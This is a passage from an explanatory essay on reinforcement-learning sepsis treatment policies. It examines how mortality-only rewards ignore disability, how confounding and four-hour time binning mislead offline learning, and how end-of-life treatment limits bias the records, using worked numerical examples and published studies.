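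Researchers disagree about how much of this is caused by sepsis itself. *Sepsis accelerates frailty and functional decline in older adults* (López-Cruz, García-Giménez and colleagues, 2026) matched 30 patients with sepsis to 30 who had the same kind of infection without sepsis. Among those reassessed a year later, frailty had worsened in 10 of 24 patients with sepsis and 2 of 26 without. However, more of the sepsis group had a history of cancer or were at risk of malnutrition to begin with. *Comparison of 6-month outcomes of sepsis versus non-sepsis critically ill patients* (Hodgson, Higgins and colleagues, 2022), which included only people on ventilators, found that survivors of sepsis had no more new disability than survivors of other illnesses of similar severity. Quality of life before the illness also strongly affects quality of life after it, according to *Understanding Long-Term Outcomes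 Following Sepsis* (Shankar-Hari and Rubenfeld, 2016).

These results are compatible if critical illness of any kind causes much of the damage, because Iwashyna and colleagues' comparison group had not needed intensive care. For a treatment policy, though, identifying the cause matters less than knowing whether a different treatment would have led to less disability.

### Harm from the treatment

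Intensive care is hard on patients even when it works. In the Japanese cohort, 61% of patients were on a ventilator through a breathing tube, for a median of five days, and 40% needed a machine to take over from their kidneys. The median hospital stay was 29 days. Iwashyna and colleagues write that lying still for long periods probably contributes to muscle damage, and that delirium, an acute confusion common in sepsis, may contribute to later cognitive decline. They suggest that better management of sedation might prevent some of the harm.

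Yende and colleagues found that patients who spent 14 or more days on a ventilator or on dialysis were more likely to have trouble walking and caring for themselves six months later. Days on vasopressors made no clear difference. Patients who need a ventilator for two weeks are also sicker than those who need it for two days, so some of the association is probably confounding by indication. In the American cohort, people who had never been on a ventilator declined about as much as the whole group, so ventilation can't explain most of the disability there.

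The AI Clinician's 25 actions are combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and don't include ventilation or dialysis, so its advice could affect disability only indirectly. Too much fluid can keep a patient on a ventilator for longer, and Iwashyna and colleagues consider it plausible that low blood pressure injures the brain. Reducing disability could therefore require either more or less treatment, and none of these cohort studies measured how a change in dose alters disability.

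The burden of treatment also matters, even when it leaves no lasting harm. A mortality-only reward has no term for the two weeks a man spends on a ventilator before he recovers fully. In systems whose records run to discharge, discounting slightly penalizes long stays, but the penalty is the same whether the patient spends the time sedated on a ventilator or sitting up in bed.

### Two treatments, one choice

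Suppose doctors can choose between two treatments for the same kind of patient. The numbers are invented outcomes for 1,000 patients under each treatment.

| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recovery | 490 | 612 |
| Severe disability | 210 | 68 |
| Death | 300 | 320 |
| Value under the AI Clinician's reward, without a discount | 40 | 36 |

Under treatment A, 70% of patients survive, and 30% of the survivors are severely disabled. Under treatment B, 68% survive, and 10% of the survivors are severely disabled. The program recommends A because 20 more people survive for every 1,000 treated. But A also leaves 142 more people severely disabled and gives 122 fewer a good recovery.

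To compare the options from a patient's point of view, give death a value of 0, good recovery a value of 1 and severe disability a value of *w*. The expected values are

$$V_A = 0.49 + 0.21\,w \qquad V_B = 0.612 + 0.068\,w$$

A is better only if 0.142*w* is greater than 0.122, so *w* must be above about 0.86. A mortality-only reward in effect sets *w* to 1 for everyone.

One way to understand *w* is through a gamble in which a severely disabled person can take a treatment that either restores full health or kills. Someone with a *w* of 0.86 would accept a risk of death of up to 14%. Anyone who would accept a higher risk has a lower *w* and should prefer B. If a person thinks severe disability is worse than death, *w* is negative and the case for B is even stronger.

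The threshold depends on two differences between the treatments:

$$w^{*} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{survival}}}{\Delta_{\text{disability}}}$$

The numerator is the extra share of patients who survive under A (0.02), and the denominator is the extra share of all patients who end up severely disabled under A (0.142). If A saved 100 more people per 1,000 instead of 20, with the same increase in disability, the threshold would fall to about 0.30, and far more patients would choose A. If A saved 20 more people per 1,000 and all 20 were severely disabled, with no other change, the threshold would be 0, and A would be right for everyone who prefers life with severe disability to death. The example therefore depends on A also harming people who would have recovered well under B, because disability among the extra survivors alone would not lead most people to choose B.

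Patients differ on *w*. Iwashyna and colleagues write that patients particularly fear lasting cognitive and physical impairment and give it heavy weight in their decisions. They cite 2002 work by Fried, Bradley and colleagues on the treatment preferences of seriously ill people.

There is some evidence that patients value survival highly. Cuthbertson, Elders and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality and quality of life in the five years after severe sepsis*, followed 439 patients from Scottish intensive care units, of whom 61% had died by five years. The survivors said they would be willing to have intensive care again if they became critically ill, which suggests they value the life they have well above death. We can't tell from this whether they would rate severe disability above 0.86, and the patients who had died could not answer.

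The EQ-5D questionnaire gives a rough sense of the scale. It asks about walking, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and researchers convert the answers into an index on which full health is 1 and death is 0. In the Japanese cohort, the median a year after discharge was 0.82. A quarter of survivors scored 0.68 or lower, and at least a quarter scored 1. If severe disability in the example were worth 0.68, B would be the better choice. But the index uses average preferences from surveys of the public, so it can't determine *w* for an individual patient. When the same survivors rated their own health from 0 to 100, the median was 60.

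Patients' goals can also give more weight to survival than the reward does. A dying man may want treatment mainly to live another three weeks, so that his daughter can get home. The AI Clinician's reward is the same whether he dies on day 4 or day 25.

### The debate over value-flexible AI

The philosophical debate about whether such systems account for patients' goals began with cancer treatment. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped to train. It sorts treatments into green, amber and red, and ranks them by disease-free survival, roughly the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. A patient who would give up some of that time to avoid severe side effects may prefer a different ranking.

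McDougall's argument carries over to sepsis policies as follows:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on how much that patient minds disability and burdensome care.
2. A mortality-only reward gives disability and burden no weight, whoever the patient is.
3. The recommendation, a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, does not show this.
4. Doctors and patients should choose treatments together, in the light of the patient's values.

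A doctor who accepts the recommendation may therefore replace the patient's values with the designers' without doctor or patient noticing. McDougall warns that when value judgments are "fixed and covert", medicine may move back towards paternalism, in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals, and thinks such systems could improve on current practice by prompting doctors and patients to discuss values they might otherwise leave unspoken.

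"Covert" is a little strong for the AI Clinician, since Komorowski and colleagues published its reward function. But a doctor who sees only a dose on a screen is unlikely to be thinking of the paper.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci (2019) objects that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks machine learning's potential to personalize medicine with large amounts of data, and fails to distinguish advice from decisions. The first objection makes little difference here because the sepsis policies are machine learning, and people chose their rewards.

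Personalization is a more serious point, but more data would not reveal how much a particular patient minds being disabled. More data can improve the estimate of a patient's chance of survival, and it could also predict disability if hospitals recorded it. Two women with identical measurements and prospects can still have *w* values of 0.5 and 0.95, and in the example they should receive different treatments. A program might estimate *w* from a patient's age or background, but that would be a guess about something doctors can often ask the patient.

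Di Nucci's best objection is that advice is different from a decision, so if the program only advises, the doctor and patient keep the authority to choose. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that the original argument was never a prediction of disaster, and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions. On that reading, both philosophers can accept that a program may advise, but they still disagree about how much the form of the advice matters.

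Di Nucci later partly conceded this point. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) treats the distinction as a continuum, because Watson supports the doctor's decision partly by producing its own ranked list. At one end the doctor barely looks at the list, and at the other the list determines the decision. The chapter also suggests that hospitals might have reason to hand over more control if a system proved much better than doctors at estimating the outcomes of treatment. That would be a good reason to trust the system's estimates but not its ranking, because ranking outcomes requires a value for each of them, and skill at prediction does not supply those values.

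### Whether a doctor can correct for the omission

Defenders of survival rewards can say that guidelines aren't tailored to individual patients either, and that good doctors adjust for this. This defense is somewhat persuasive for Watson, because the system also shows the side effects of each treatment and links to the research behind it. An oncologist whose patient dreads nausea can use that information when choosing a treatment.

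The sepsis policies give the doctor much less information. At best, the doctor could see the action values, 40 for A and 36 for B. Suppose the patient has a *w* of 0.5, so that B is the better choice. If the disability rates were reversed, with 10% of survivors disabled under A and 30% under B, the values would still be 40 and 36. But A would then be better on both survival and disability, and so the right choice for this patient. Even a doctor who knows that the reward ignores disability therefore can't tell from the values which treatment is better for this patient.

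The doctor would have to supply the missing disability rates from general knowledge. The doctor might know enough to do this when choosing whether to operate, but is unlikely to know how disability rates differ between giving 300 and 600 mL of fluid over the next four hours. An action value is also an estimate of survival if every later treatment follows the policy, so it doesn't apply to the patient's actual care if the doctor intends to keep adjusting treatment for the patient's goals.

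Hospitals might also misread a doctor's decision to adjust the policy's advice to a patient's goals. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss how physicians should work with AI systems when the two disagree. With a mortality-only policy, a doctor may depart from the advice because the survival estimate looks wrong, or may accept the estimate but depart because of what the patient wants. A hospital that tracks how often its staff follow the program would count both as deviations. A reward that weighted disability separately for each patient would remove some of this ambiguity, but it would require data on disability.

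Another reply is that doctors settle a patient's goals before they choose doses, so once the patient or family has agreed to full treatment, the program only has to keep the patient alive. Emergency doctors do have to aim for survival in the first hour or so, when the patient may be too confused to talk and there is no time to find a relative. But the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends discussing goals preferably within 72 hours, and the AI Clinician's data end 48 hours after the estimated onset of sepsis. For many patients, the program could have given its last recommendation before anyone discussed their goals.

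An early conversation also usually settles a broader question than the choice between A and B. A woman who agrees to intensive care has said that she wants a chance to live, but not whether she would accept 14 more chances in 100 of severe disability in exchange for two more chances in 100 of survival. An early agreement can make a large difference, however, when the decision is whether to refuse life support.

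Even if nearly everyone in early septic shock wants to survive, as the Scottish survivors suggest, survival may be a poor default for some of them. Both options in the example offer a good chance of survival, so a patient can want very much to live and still prefer B. With a *w* of 0.7, life with severe disability is far better than death, yet B scores 0.66 and A scores 0.64. A is right only for patients who value life with severe disability almost as highly as a good recovery. Some people do, and the default serves them well. It is less safe to assume that everyone does, and the international sepsis panel, which made most of its advice conditional, doesn't assume it.

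### When survival and recovery go together

The most practical defense of a survival reward is the empirical claim that life-saving treatments can also prevent disability. Restoring blood flow, for example, may save a patient's life and also protect the brain and kidneys. If a treatment leads to more survivors and fewer severely disabled people, it is better for every patient who prefers a good recovery to disability, whatever the value of *w*. Rewarding survival alone would then select the right treatment without measuring disability.

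Research on vasopressin offers some evidence that mortality and the need for organ support do not always change together. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a reward that combined death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. When doctors' decisions matched the program's advice, the odds of death were 19% lower and the odds of needing kidney support were 53% lower, but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. These are associations in past records, which confounding could explain, and the team had no data on survivors' later cognition or function.

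The defense is weaker when two treatments lead to similar survival, as in CLOVERS and the four trials of generous and sparing fluid. A mortality-only policy may then select a treatment because of small errors in its estimates. A patient would reasonably consider other outcomes, such as days on a ventilator or the chance of going home.

In the trial of blood pressure targets, the higher target made no difference to deaths, but it led to more atrial fibrillation and, among people with long-standing high blood pressure, less dialysis. One such patient may fear dialysis most, while another may already have had a stroke from an irregular heartbeat and fear a second. They have good reasons to choose different targets, but a reward based on death provides no basis for either choice.

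Nobody knows how often a sepsis policy would face a choice as stark as the one between A and B. The evidence that fluid or vasopressor doses affect long-term disability is thin, so such choices may be rare. Researchers can't find out from MIMIC or eICU, because neither database records how survivors live after they leave hospital.

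## Confounding and timing errors in the records

Even if hospitals recorded how every survivor was living a year later, a program would still have to infer each dose's effect from the records of past patients. Many of the factors that lead doctors to choose a dose also affect whether the patient dies, which causes confounding by indication.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have mild disease and half have severe disease. Doctors give a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

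| Severity | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All patients | 42 of 100 (42%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups. In the totals, it appears to raise mortality from 24% to 42%, because 80 of the 100 patients who received it were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not.

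If the program's states include severity, it compares patients of similar severity. With the AI Clinician's rewards and no discount, the average return for mild cases is 80 with the drug and 70 without it. For severe cases it is 0 with the drug and −20 without it, so the program recommends the drug for everyone. If the states leave severity out, the program compares all treated patients with all untreated ones. The average return is then 16 with the drug and 52 without it, so the program recommends the drug for nobody.

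The same data also make the program's mistaken policy look like an improvement on the doctors' choices. Under those choices, 66 of the 200 patients died, which gives a value of 34. The program predicts a value of 52 for its policy, 18 points better. But if a hospital stopped giving the drug, 15% of the mild cases and 60% of the severe ones would die, or 37.5% overall, and the true value would be 25, which is 9 points worse than under the doctors.

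Something like this has happened with real sepsis data. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III with a reward that depended only on survival. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores, because the records contained hardly any untreated patients with scores that high. Raghu and colleagues' SOFA-based reward had led to similar advice for the same reason. The data included severity, so the lack of comparable untreated patients contributed to this advice at least as much as a missing variable did.

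Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found that their sepsis policies became "biased towards inaction" when a single state mixed patients who differed in important ways.

The AI Clinician's advice only partly fits this pattern. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave, as the table would predict, but more vasopressor. Other hidden causes can push the estimate the other way, so confounding may not always make a policy too timid. For instance, doctors may stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that the records have no goal-of-care label to identify these cases.

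### The assumption behind the method

Offline learning gives correct values only if the records contain every important cause that affects both the treatment and the outcome. This has to hold at every step. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call the assumption sequential ignorability and observe that researchers often leave it unstated. In simplified form, it is

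$$A_t \;\perp\; Y(a_1,\dots,a_T) \;\big|\; H_t \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

*A*ₜ is the treatment the doctor chose at step *t*, and *H*ₜ is the patient's recorded history up to then. *Y*(*a*₁,…,*a*_T) is the result the patient would have had under a given sequence of treatments, including sequences the patient never received. The symbol ⊥ means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice gives no further information about those results. This condition fails in the table when severity is missing, because a patient who got the drug was probably severely ill.

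A program like the AI Clinician needs an even stronger assumption because it replaces each patient's history with one of 750 states. The assumption must hold among all the patients in a state, whatever happened to them earlier. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of a vasopressor. To predict how a patient will respond to the next dose, a doctor might need to know the last dose, the total so far, or each time the patient received the drug. If the state omits the relevant information, the program can't adjust for it, even though it was measured.

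No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder. Researchers have to justify this assumption from knowledge of the disease, which is hard to do for sepsis.

States built from demographics, vital signs and laboratory results leave out the source of the infection and whether it has been controlled. Two patients can have the same blood pressure, lactate and SOFA score when one is waiting for an operation on a perforated bowel and the other had an infected, blocked kidney drained an hour ago. The first will probably need more fluid and vasopressor and is more likely to die, whatever the doses. Because the program can't tell the two patients apart, it attributes some of the damage from the bowel to the drugs. MIMIC contains diagnoses and procedures, but hospitals assign diagnosis codes after the stay, and a code for peritonitis doesn't show when the surgeon controlled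 the infection.

The records can also omit earlier illness. Namkoong and colleagues point out that many emergency patients have no previous record at the hospital, so conditions that complicate sepsis go unrecorded. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. A doctor who suspects heart failure will also be cautious with fluid. If those patients die more often, small volumes of fluid will look worse than they are, the opposite of the bias in the table.

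Doctors also act on what they see and what patients tell them. A nurse may notice that a man's skin has turned mottled and he no longer follows the conversation, and the doctor may raise the norepinephrine before the next lactate result arrives. The database contains the dose, but the signs that prompted it appear only in a free-text note, if at all.

These gaps multiply over many steps. If a program underestimates how likely doctors were to choose a given dose by a factor of 1.1 at each step, it would underestimate the probability of an 18-step sequence by a factor of about 5.6 (1.1¹⁸). Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at every decision can bias the estimated value of a policy by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

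### Which dose gets the credit

All of a patient's doses share one late outcome, so the program can separate their effects only through the states in between. If a doctor gives too little fluid at step 3 and corrects it at step 5, the program can learn that the step 3 dose was too low only if the states after step 3 show that the patient was worse off.

Doses usually have small effects on mortality, which take very large numbers of patients to detect. A randomized trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% needs about 6,000 patients in each group. The AI Clinician learned from roughly 13,700 admissions in total, and pooling them across states helps only if the states are defined correctly.

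Gottesman and colleagues tested how much a policy's advice depends on how patient states are defined. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, which served as the states, and learned a policy. They then repeated the procedure four times with a different random start for the sorting algorithm. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The patients and the survival reward were the same throughout. At least in this simple design, much of the advice came from how the algorithm happened to group the measurements.

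In diabetes, a program can receive a reward at every step for keeping blood sugar in range. A sepsis program could likewise receive a reward for a fall in lactate over the next four hours. That would shorten the time between dose and result, so fewer other events could affect the result. But it wouldn't remove the confounding, because a patient with an undrained abscess will also have a higher lactate four hours later.

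### Doses and measurements in the wrong order

Four-hour steps can also mix up the order of events. Suppose a man's mean blood pressure averages 72 mm Hg between 8 p.m. and midnight. It drops to 50 at 1 a.m., a nurse starts norepinephrine at 1:15, and the pressure is back up to 68 by 2 a.m. The average from midnight to 4 a.m. is 62.

If the program pairs measurements and doses from the same four hours, its record shows a patient with a blood pressure of 62 who received norepinephrine, even though that reading is partly the drug's effect. At the bedside, the program would have to advise at midnight or 1 a.m., before the later readings were available. *Off by a beat* (Tang et al., 2026) addresses this problem, in which states and actions are out of time order.

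The usual fix is to pair each dose with the measurements from the previous time window. This stops the program from using readings taken after the dose, but it can create a different error. If a patient receives norepinephrine because his blood pressure fell from 72 to 62, the paired data can show him receiving it at a healthy 72, for no visible reason, and then dropping to 62, so the fall that caused the treatment looks like its result.

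Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often resampling reverses cause and effect in MIMIC-IV records of insulin infusions. They examined cases where a blood sugar reading and the insulin rate change that followed it fell in the same window. After the shift to the previous window, more than 70% of those pairs were reversed, and the share rose as the windows got wider. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled the data into fixed intervals.

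To test whether this harms the resulting policies, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies, and changed it so that decisions came at irregular times. To generate the records, they trained a program inside the simulator to act as a competent doctor. They then used three offline learning methods to train policies on the original records and on versions resampled at intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours.

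With four-hour windows, all three methods did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on the original timings. Evaluation on the resampled records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The methods failed even though the reward was early and frequent, scoring blood sugar at every stage.

Insulin for diabetes is a simpler problem than sepsis, and the simulator drew the gaps between decisions at random, whereas real doctors return sooner when a patient is getting worse. Frost and colleagues caution that their simplified setting may be more sensitive to binning than a real ward. But the reversal they counted in MIMIC-IV came from real patients, and a vasopressor can act within minutes, so sepsis data in four-hour bins very likely has the same problem.

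### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Sun and Tang compared time steps of different lengths on sepsis, using 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and keeping the rest of the method the same. The learning method ruled out treatments that doctors seldom gave in similar states. A one-hour dose and a four-hour dose aren't directly comparable, so the researchers scaled the fluid ranges to the step length and converted each policy's doses to score it on records of every step length.

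The table gives the estimated values for the more stable of their two versions. The doctors' own treatment scores 94.09 out of 100.

| Policy's time step | 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 93.48 | 94.87 | 94.12 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 95.16 | 94.87 | 94.13 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 91.35 | 94.92 | 92.66 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 91.80 | 94.37 | 94.06 |

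Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is thin. Fifteen of the 16 confidence intervals include the doctors' score of 94.09, and the other, for the two-hour policy on one-hour records, starts at 94.12. The four-hour policy has both the highest and the lowest score in the table. The comparison included only stays of at least eight hours, and because the discount was 0.99 per step, changing the step length also changed the reward.

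The study shows that the four-hour step is a convention with no particular support. Shorter steps should also reduce reversals of cause and effect, if sepsis data behave like the insulin data. But the study's scores come from resampled records, and this kind of evaluation was misleading in the diabetes simulator, so we can't tell from them which step length would be safest for patients.

### Checking whether the patients are comparable

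Researchers outside machine learning routinely check for confounding by assessing covariate balance. They test whether patients who received different treatments are similar after adjustment for the doctors' choices.

In the drug example, the adjustment gives each patient a weight equal to one divided by the share of similar patients who got the same treatment. Each mild patient on the drug counts five times, because only 20% of mild patients received it, and each severe patient on the drug counts 1.25 times. Each treatment group then represents 100 mild and 100 severe patients. Weighted mortality is 30% with the drug and 37.5% without it, which is the correct comparison. For a series of decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the weights at each step.

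Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis design, which has 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. They trained models to predict which treatment doctors would choose, used the predictions to weight the patients, and compared the groups' measurements. On test data, the weighting made the groups more alike only for the first two steps, or eight hours. For fluid doses alone, which had five levels, it helped for four steps. The full design did not meet a common rule of thumb for balance, which accepts a standardized difference of up to 0.25.

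Part of the difficulty is the number of possible treatment sequences. Two steps with 25 options allow 625 sequences, and four steps allow 390,625, many times the number of patients. Few patients share a sequence, and a few end up with very large weights.

Statisticians often control such weights by capping them or rescaling them to a fixed total. Spear and colleagues show that, over a long sequence, either fix makes the weights nearly equal, so the comparison moves back toward the unweighted one. The later steps therefore only seemed balanced after these fixes.

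The sepsis studies may have failed the check because of hidden confounding or a poor model of doctors' choices, or because the check is too noisy over 18 steps. It is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, nobody has shown that the groups are comparable after the first few hours. Passing the check would not prove that they are, because it compares only measured characteristics. Two groups can have similar lactate levels but differ in how many patients have an undrained abscess.

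### A stroke reward that counted disability

If the mortality-only reward were the main source of these errors, a reward that included disability should do better. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used such a reward to train policies to choose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins for 44,894 stroke patients in a South Korean registry. The reward used patients' scores three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms through grades of disability to 6 for death.

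At first the policy seemed to outperform the doctors, with an estimated value 0.0069 higher (p = 0.048) on a scale where one Rankin point is worth about 0.167. Rhee then added a penalty when patients got worse within 72 hours. Early rewards like this should make credit easier to assign. The apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Next, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from pre-treatment information and subtracted the prediction from the reward, so that a patient scored well only by doing better than predicted. The gain fell to 0.0033, and then to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) after Rhee applied the same correction to the early penalty. Among 35,744 patients with a Rankin score at one year, an apparent gain of 0.0133 fell to −0.0004.

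According to Rhee, the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival, so the estimate counted differences in severity as a benefit of treatment. In theory, though, subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's condition at arrival should not change the comparison, because both policies start with the same patients and so lose the same amount on average. The fall in the estimated gain therefore suggests that the original estimate had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was among its 421 variables. The corrected three-month reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which could explain some of the fall. The one-year comparison did not have this problem, and its gain disappeared completely.

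The correction can also remove some real benefit, up to 27% of the treatment effect by Rhee's estimate. Allowing for that raises the three-month gain only to about 0.0045, less than 3% of a Rankin point. Most patients in these hospitals already received the treatment that guidelines recommend, so there was little room to improve.

The first result had passed a common test for hidden confounding, the E-value, which estimates how strongly an unmeasured cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result. Rhee used a non-standard conversion to calculate an E-value of about 18 for the gain of 0.0101, which would normally be reassuring. The test doesn't cover errors from causes that the researchers measured but failed to adjust for properly.

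A better reward can change which outcomes the program is trained to improve, and rewards closer to each dose can reduce the noise from a single late result, but neither change can supply the doctor's reasons for a dose or correct the order of events in the records. If the invented drug table counted severe disability instead of deaths, with the same numbers, the program would make the same mistake.

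### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to put more of what doctors knew into the state. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues reduced the bias towards inaction by giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes before grouping patients into states, so the patients within each state had more in common. Sun and Tang used a neural network that summarizes all of a patient's measurements and treatments so far.

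A state that captures severity fairly well can still leave enough confounding to reverse the program's advice. Suppose a blood test in the drug example correctly classifies nine out of ten patients as mild or severe, regardless of treatment and outcome. Among patients the test labels severe, mortality is still higher with the drug (48.9%) than without it (46.2%). Among those it labels mild, mortality is 22.3% with the drug and 16.2% without it. The program would still advise against the drug, even though it helps everyone. Adding more detail to the state may reduce the confounding, but it also leaves fewer similar patients to compare.

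Researchers can address timing errors by keeping the original times of measurements and doses. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses models that allow the time between decisions to vary, and Frost and colleagues trained their successful policies the same way. This should be easier to adopt than a fix for confounding, because the databases already contain the times. However, it depends on staff having entered the times accurately, and a nurse busy with a patient in shock may not have done so.

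When a cause is missing from the records, researchers can calculate how much it might bias their results. Namkoong and colleagues limit how far a hidden factor could change the odds of treatment, then work out the worst value a policy could have within that limit. Their method extends one that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for single decisions, which the drug table can illustrate. Suppose severity is unrecorded, and an analyst assumes that no hidden factor more than doubles a patient's odds of getting the drug. Mortality would then be at least 34% if everyone received the drug and at most 31% if nobody did, so the drug still looks harmful. If the analyst allows a factor of four, mortality would be at least 29% with the drug and at most 40% without it, and the data no longer show whether the drug is harmful. In the table, severe patients have 16 times the odds of mild ones, so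 an analyst who assumed a factor of two would wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful.

The limit has to come from medical judgment, and with many decisions the bounds quickly become too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also consider hidden factors that affect only one decision. They obtain informative bounds in a simulated sepsis problem where that decision is whether to start antibiotics on arrival, and they assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. This assumption is plausible for a first antibiotic, but much less so for norepinephrine, which staff keep adjusting while they watch the patient.

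Negative controls test for confounding by checking for an effect that cannot exist. For example, a dose given at noon can't change the lactate measured at 8 a.m. If patients who got more fluid at noon already had higher lactate at 8 a.m., even after adjustment for everything in the state, then the state is missing something about why doctors gave the fluid. The test works only if the state excludes the 8 a.m. lactate. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the state may still be missing a reason for the dose that doesn't affect lactate.

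Some methods correct the estimate with a measurement related to the hidden cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this idea in three simulated problems with one decision each. Policies that used the related measurement kept earning high rewards as the confounding grew stronger, while standard policies got worse. The designers of a simulation know that their measurement tracks the hidden cause, but a researcher using a hospital database would have to find one that tracks an undrained abscess or a doctor's bedside impression, and the records could not confirm that it did.

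## Decisions to limit treatment and recommendations for aggressive care

Doctors sometimes give a low dose because they, the patient or the family have decided to stop trying to prolong the patient's life. A decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment is called a treatment-limiting decision. It may rule out a single measure, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the heart stops, or end everything except the relief of pain and distress (comfort care). A program trained on the records has data on the low dose and the death that follows, but usually not on the decision.

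### How many deaths follow such a decision

*Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) covers 111,354 adults treated in 67 Swedish units between 2019 and 2024. Of the 24,446 who died within 30 days, 71.5% had a recorded limit on treatment.

Limits on treatment are common in sepsis too. *Timing matters* (Amacher, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a Swiss national registry that includes 31,498 stays for sepsis or septic shock. Doctors had set a limit by the time of admission in 17% of these stays and set one later in another 14%.

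Data from the eICU database are used to train many treatment policies. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) counted limits on treatment in that database, but only those within 24 hours of admission. They found such limits in 9.9% of 136,236 admissions. Those patients accounted for 3,986 of the 12,061 deaths in hospital, or about a third.

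End-of-life practices vary widely between places. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covered 199 units in 36 countries. Among patients who died or had treatment limited, doctors withdrew treatment from 53% in Northern Europe and 6% in Latin America. A policy trained on data from one Boston hospital therefore learns partly from that hospital's end-of-life practices.

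Most treatment limits don't directly affect the drugs that sepsis policies control. Of the limits that doctors in Sweden first set in intensive care, 92% ruled out CPR, 13% withheld vasopressors and similar drugs, and 12% withdrew them.

### How comfort care makes a low dose look dangerous

Suppose 200 patients are in the same recorded state. Half get a high dose of vasopressor and half get a low one.

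| Dose and aim of care | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High dose, full treatment | 100 | 50 |
| Low dose, full treatment | 60 | 30 |
| Low dose, comfort care | 40 | 38 |

Under full treatment, half the patients die on either dose, so the dose makes no difference. But if the state leaves out the aim of care, the program compares 50 deaths in 100 on the high dose with 68 in 100 on the low dose. With the AI Clinician's rewards and no discount, the high dose is worth 0 and the low dose −36. The program therefore recommends the high dose for everyone in that state, including the 40 patients for whom doctors had stopped trying to prolong life.

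In the earlier example of confounding, the sickest patients got more of the drug, which made the drug look harmful. Here the patients most likely to die get less of it, which makes more treatment look better than it is. Both errors can affect the same state and may partly cancel out.

*Life-sustaining therapy limitation in critical illness* found fewer limits among patients who needed organ support at the start of their stay, possibly because doctors begin with full treatment and reconsider later. The effect in the example is probably too large for an average state. On the Swedish figures, roughly 6 patients in 100 would have a limit that covers vasopressors, compared with 20 in 100 in the example. The share should be higher in states that describe dying patients, where a recommendation for more treatment would matter most.

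### What exclusion rules catch and miss

The AI Clinician's designers knew about this problem and excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. They had no direct label for withdrawal, so they inferred it when a patient died within 24 hours of the end of data collection, had received vasopressors at some point, and was no longer on them when data collection ended. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reran the released code on MIMIC-III and describe the same three conditions in *Trajectory Inspection*.

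If this rule removed all 38 comfort-care deaths in the example, 62 patients would remain on the low dose, of whom 30 died. Their mortality would be 48%, and the low dose would look 3 points better than the high one. This small error arises because the rule removes only patients who died, so the two survivors of comfort care remain. If the rule removed only half of the 38, mortality on the low dose would be 60% and its value −21, so the program would still recommend the high dose.

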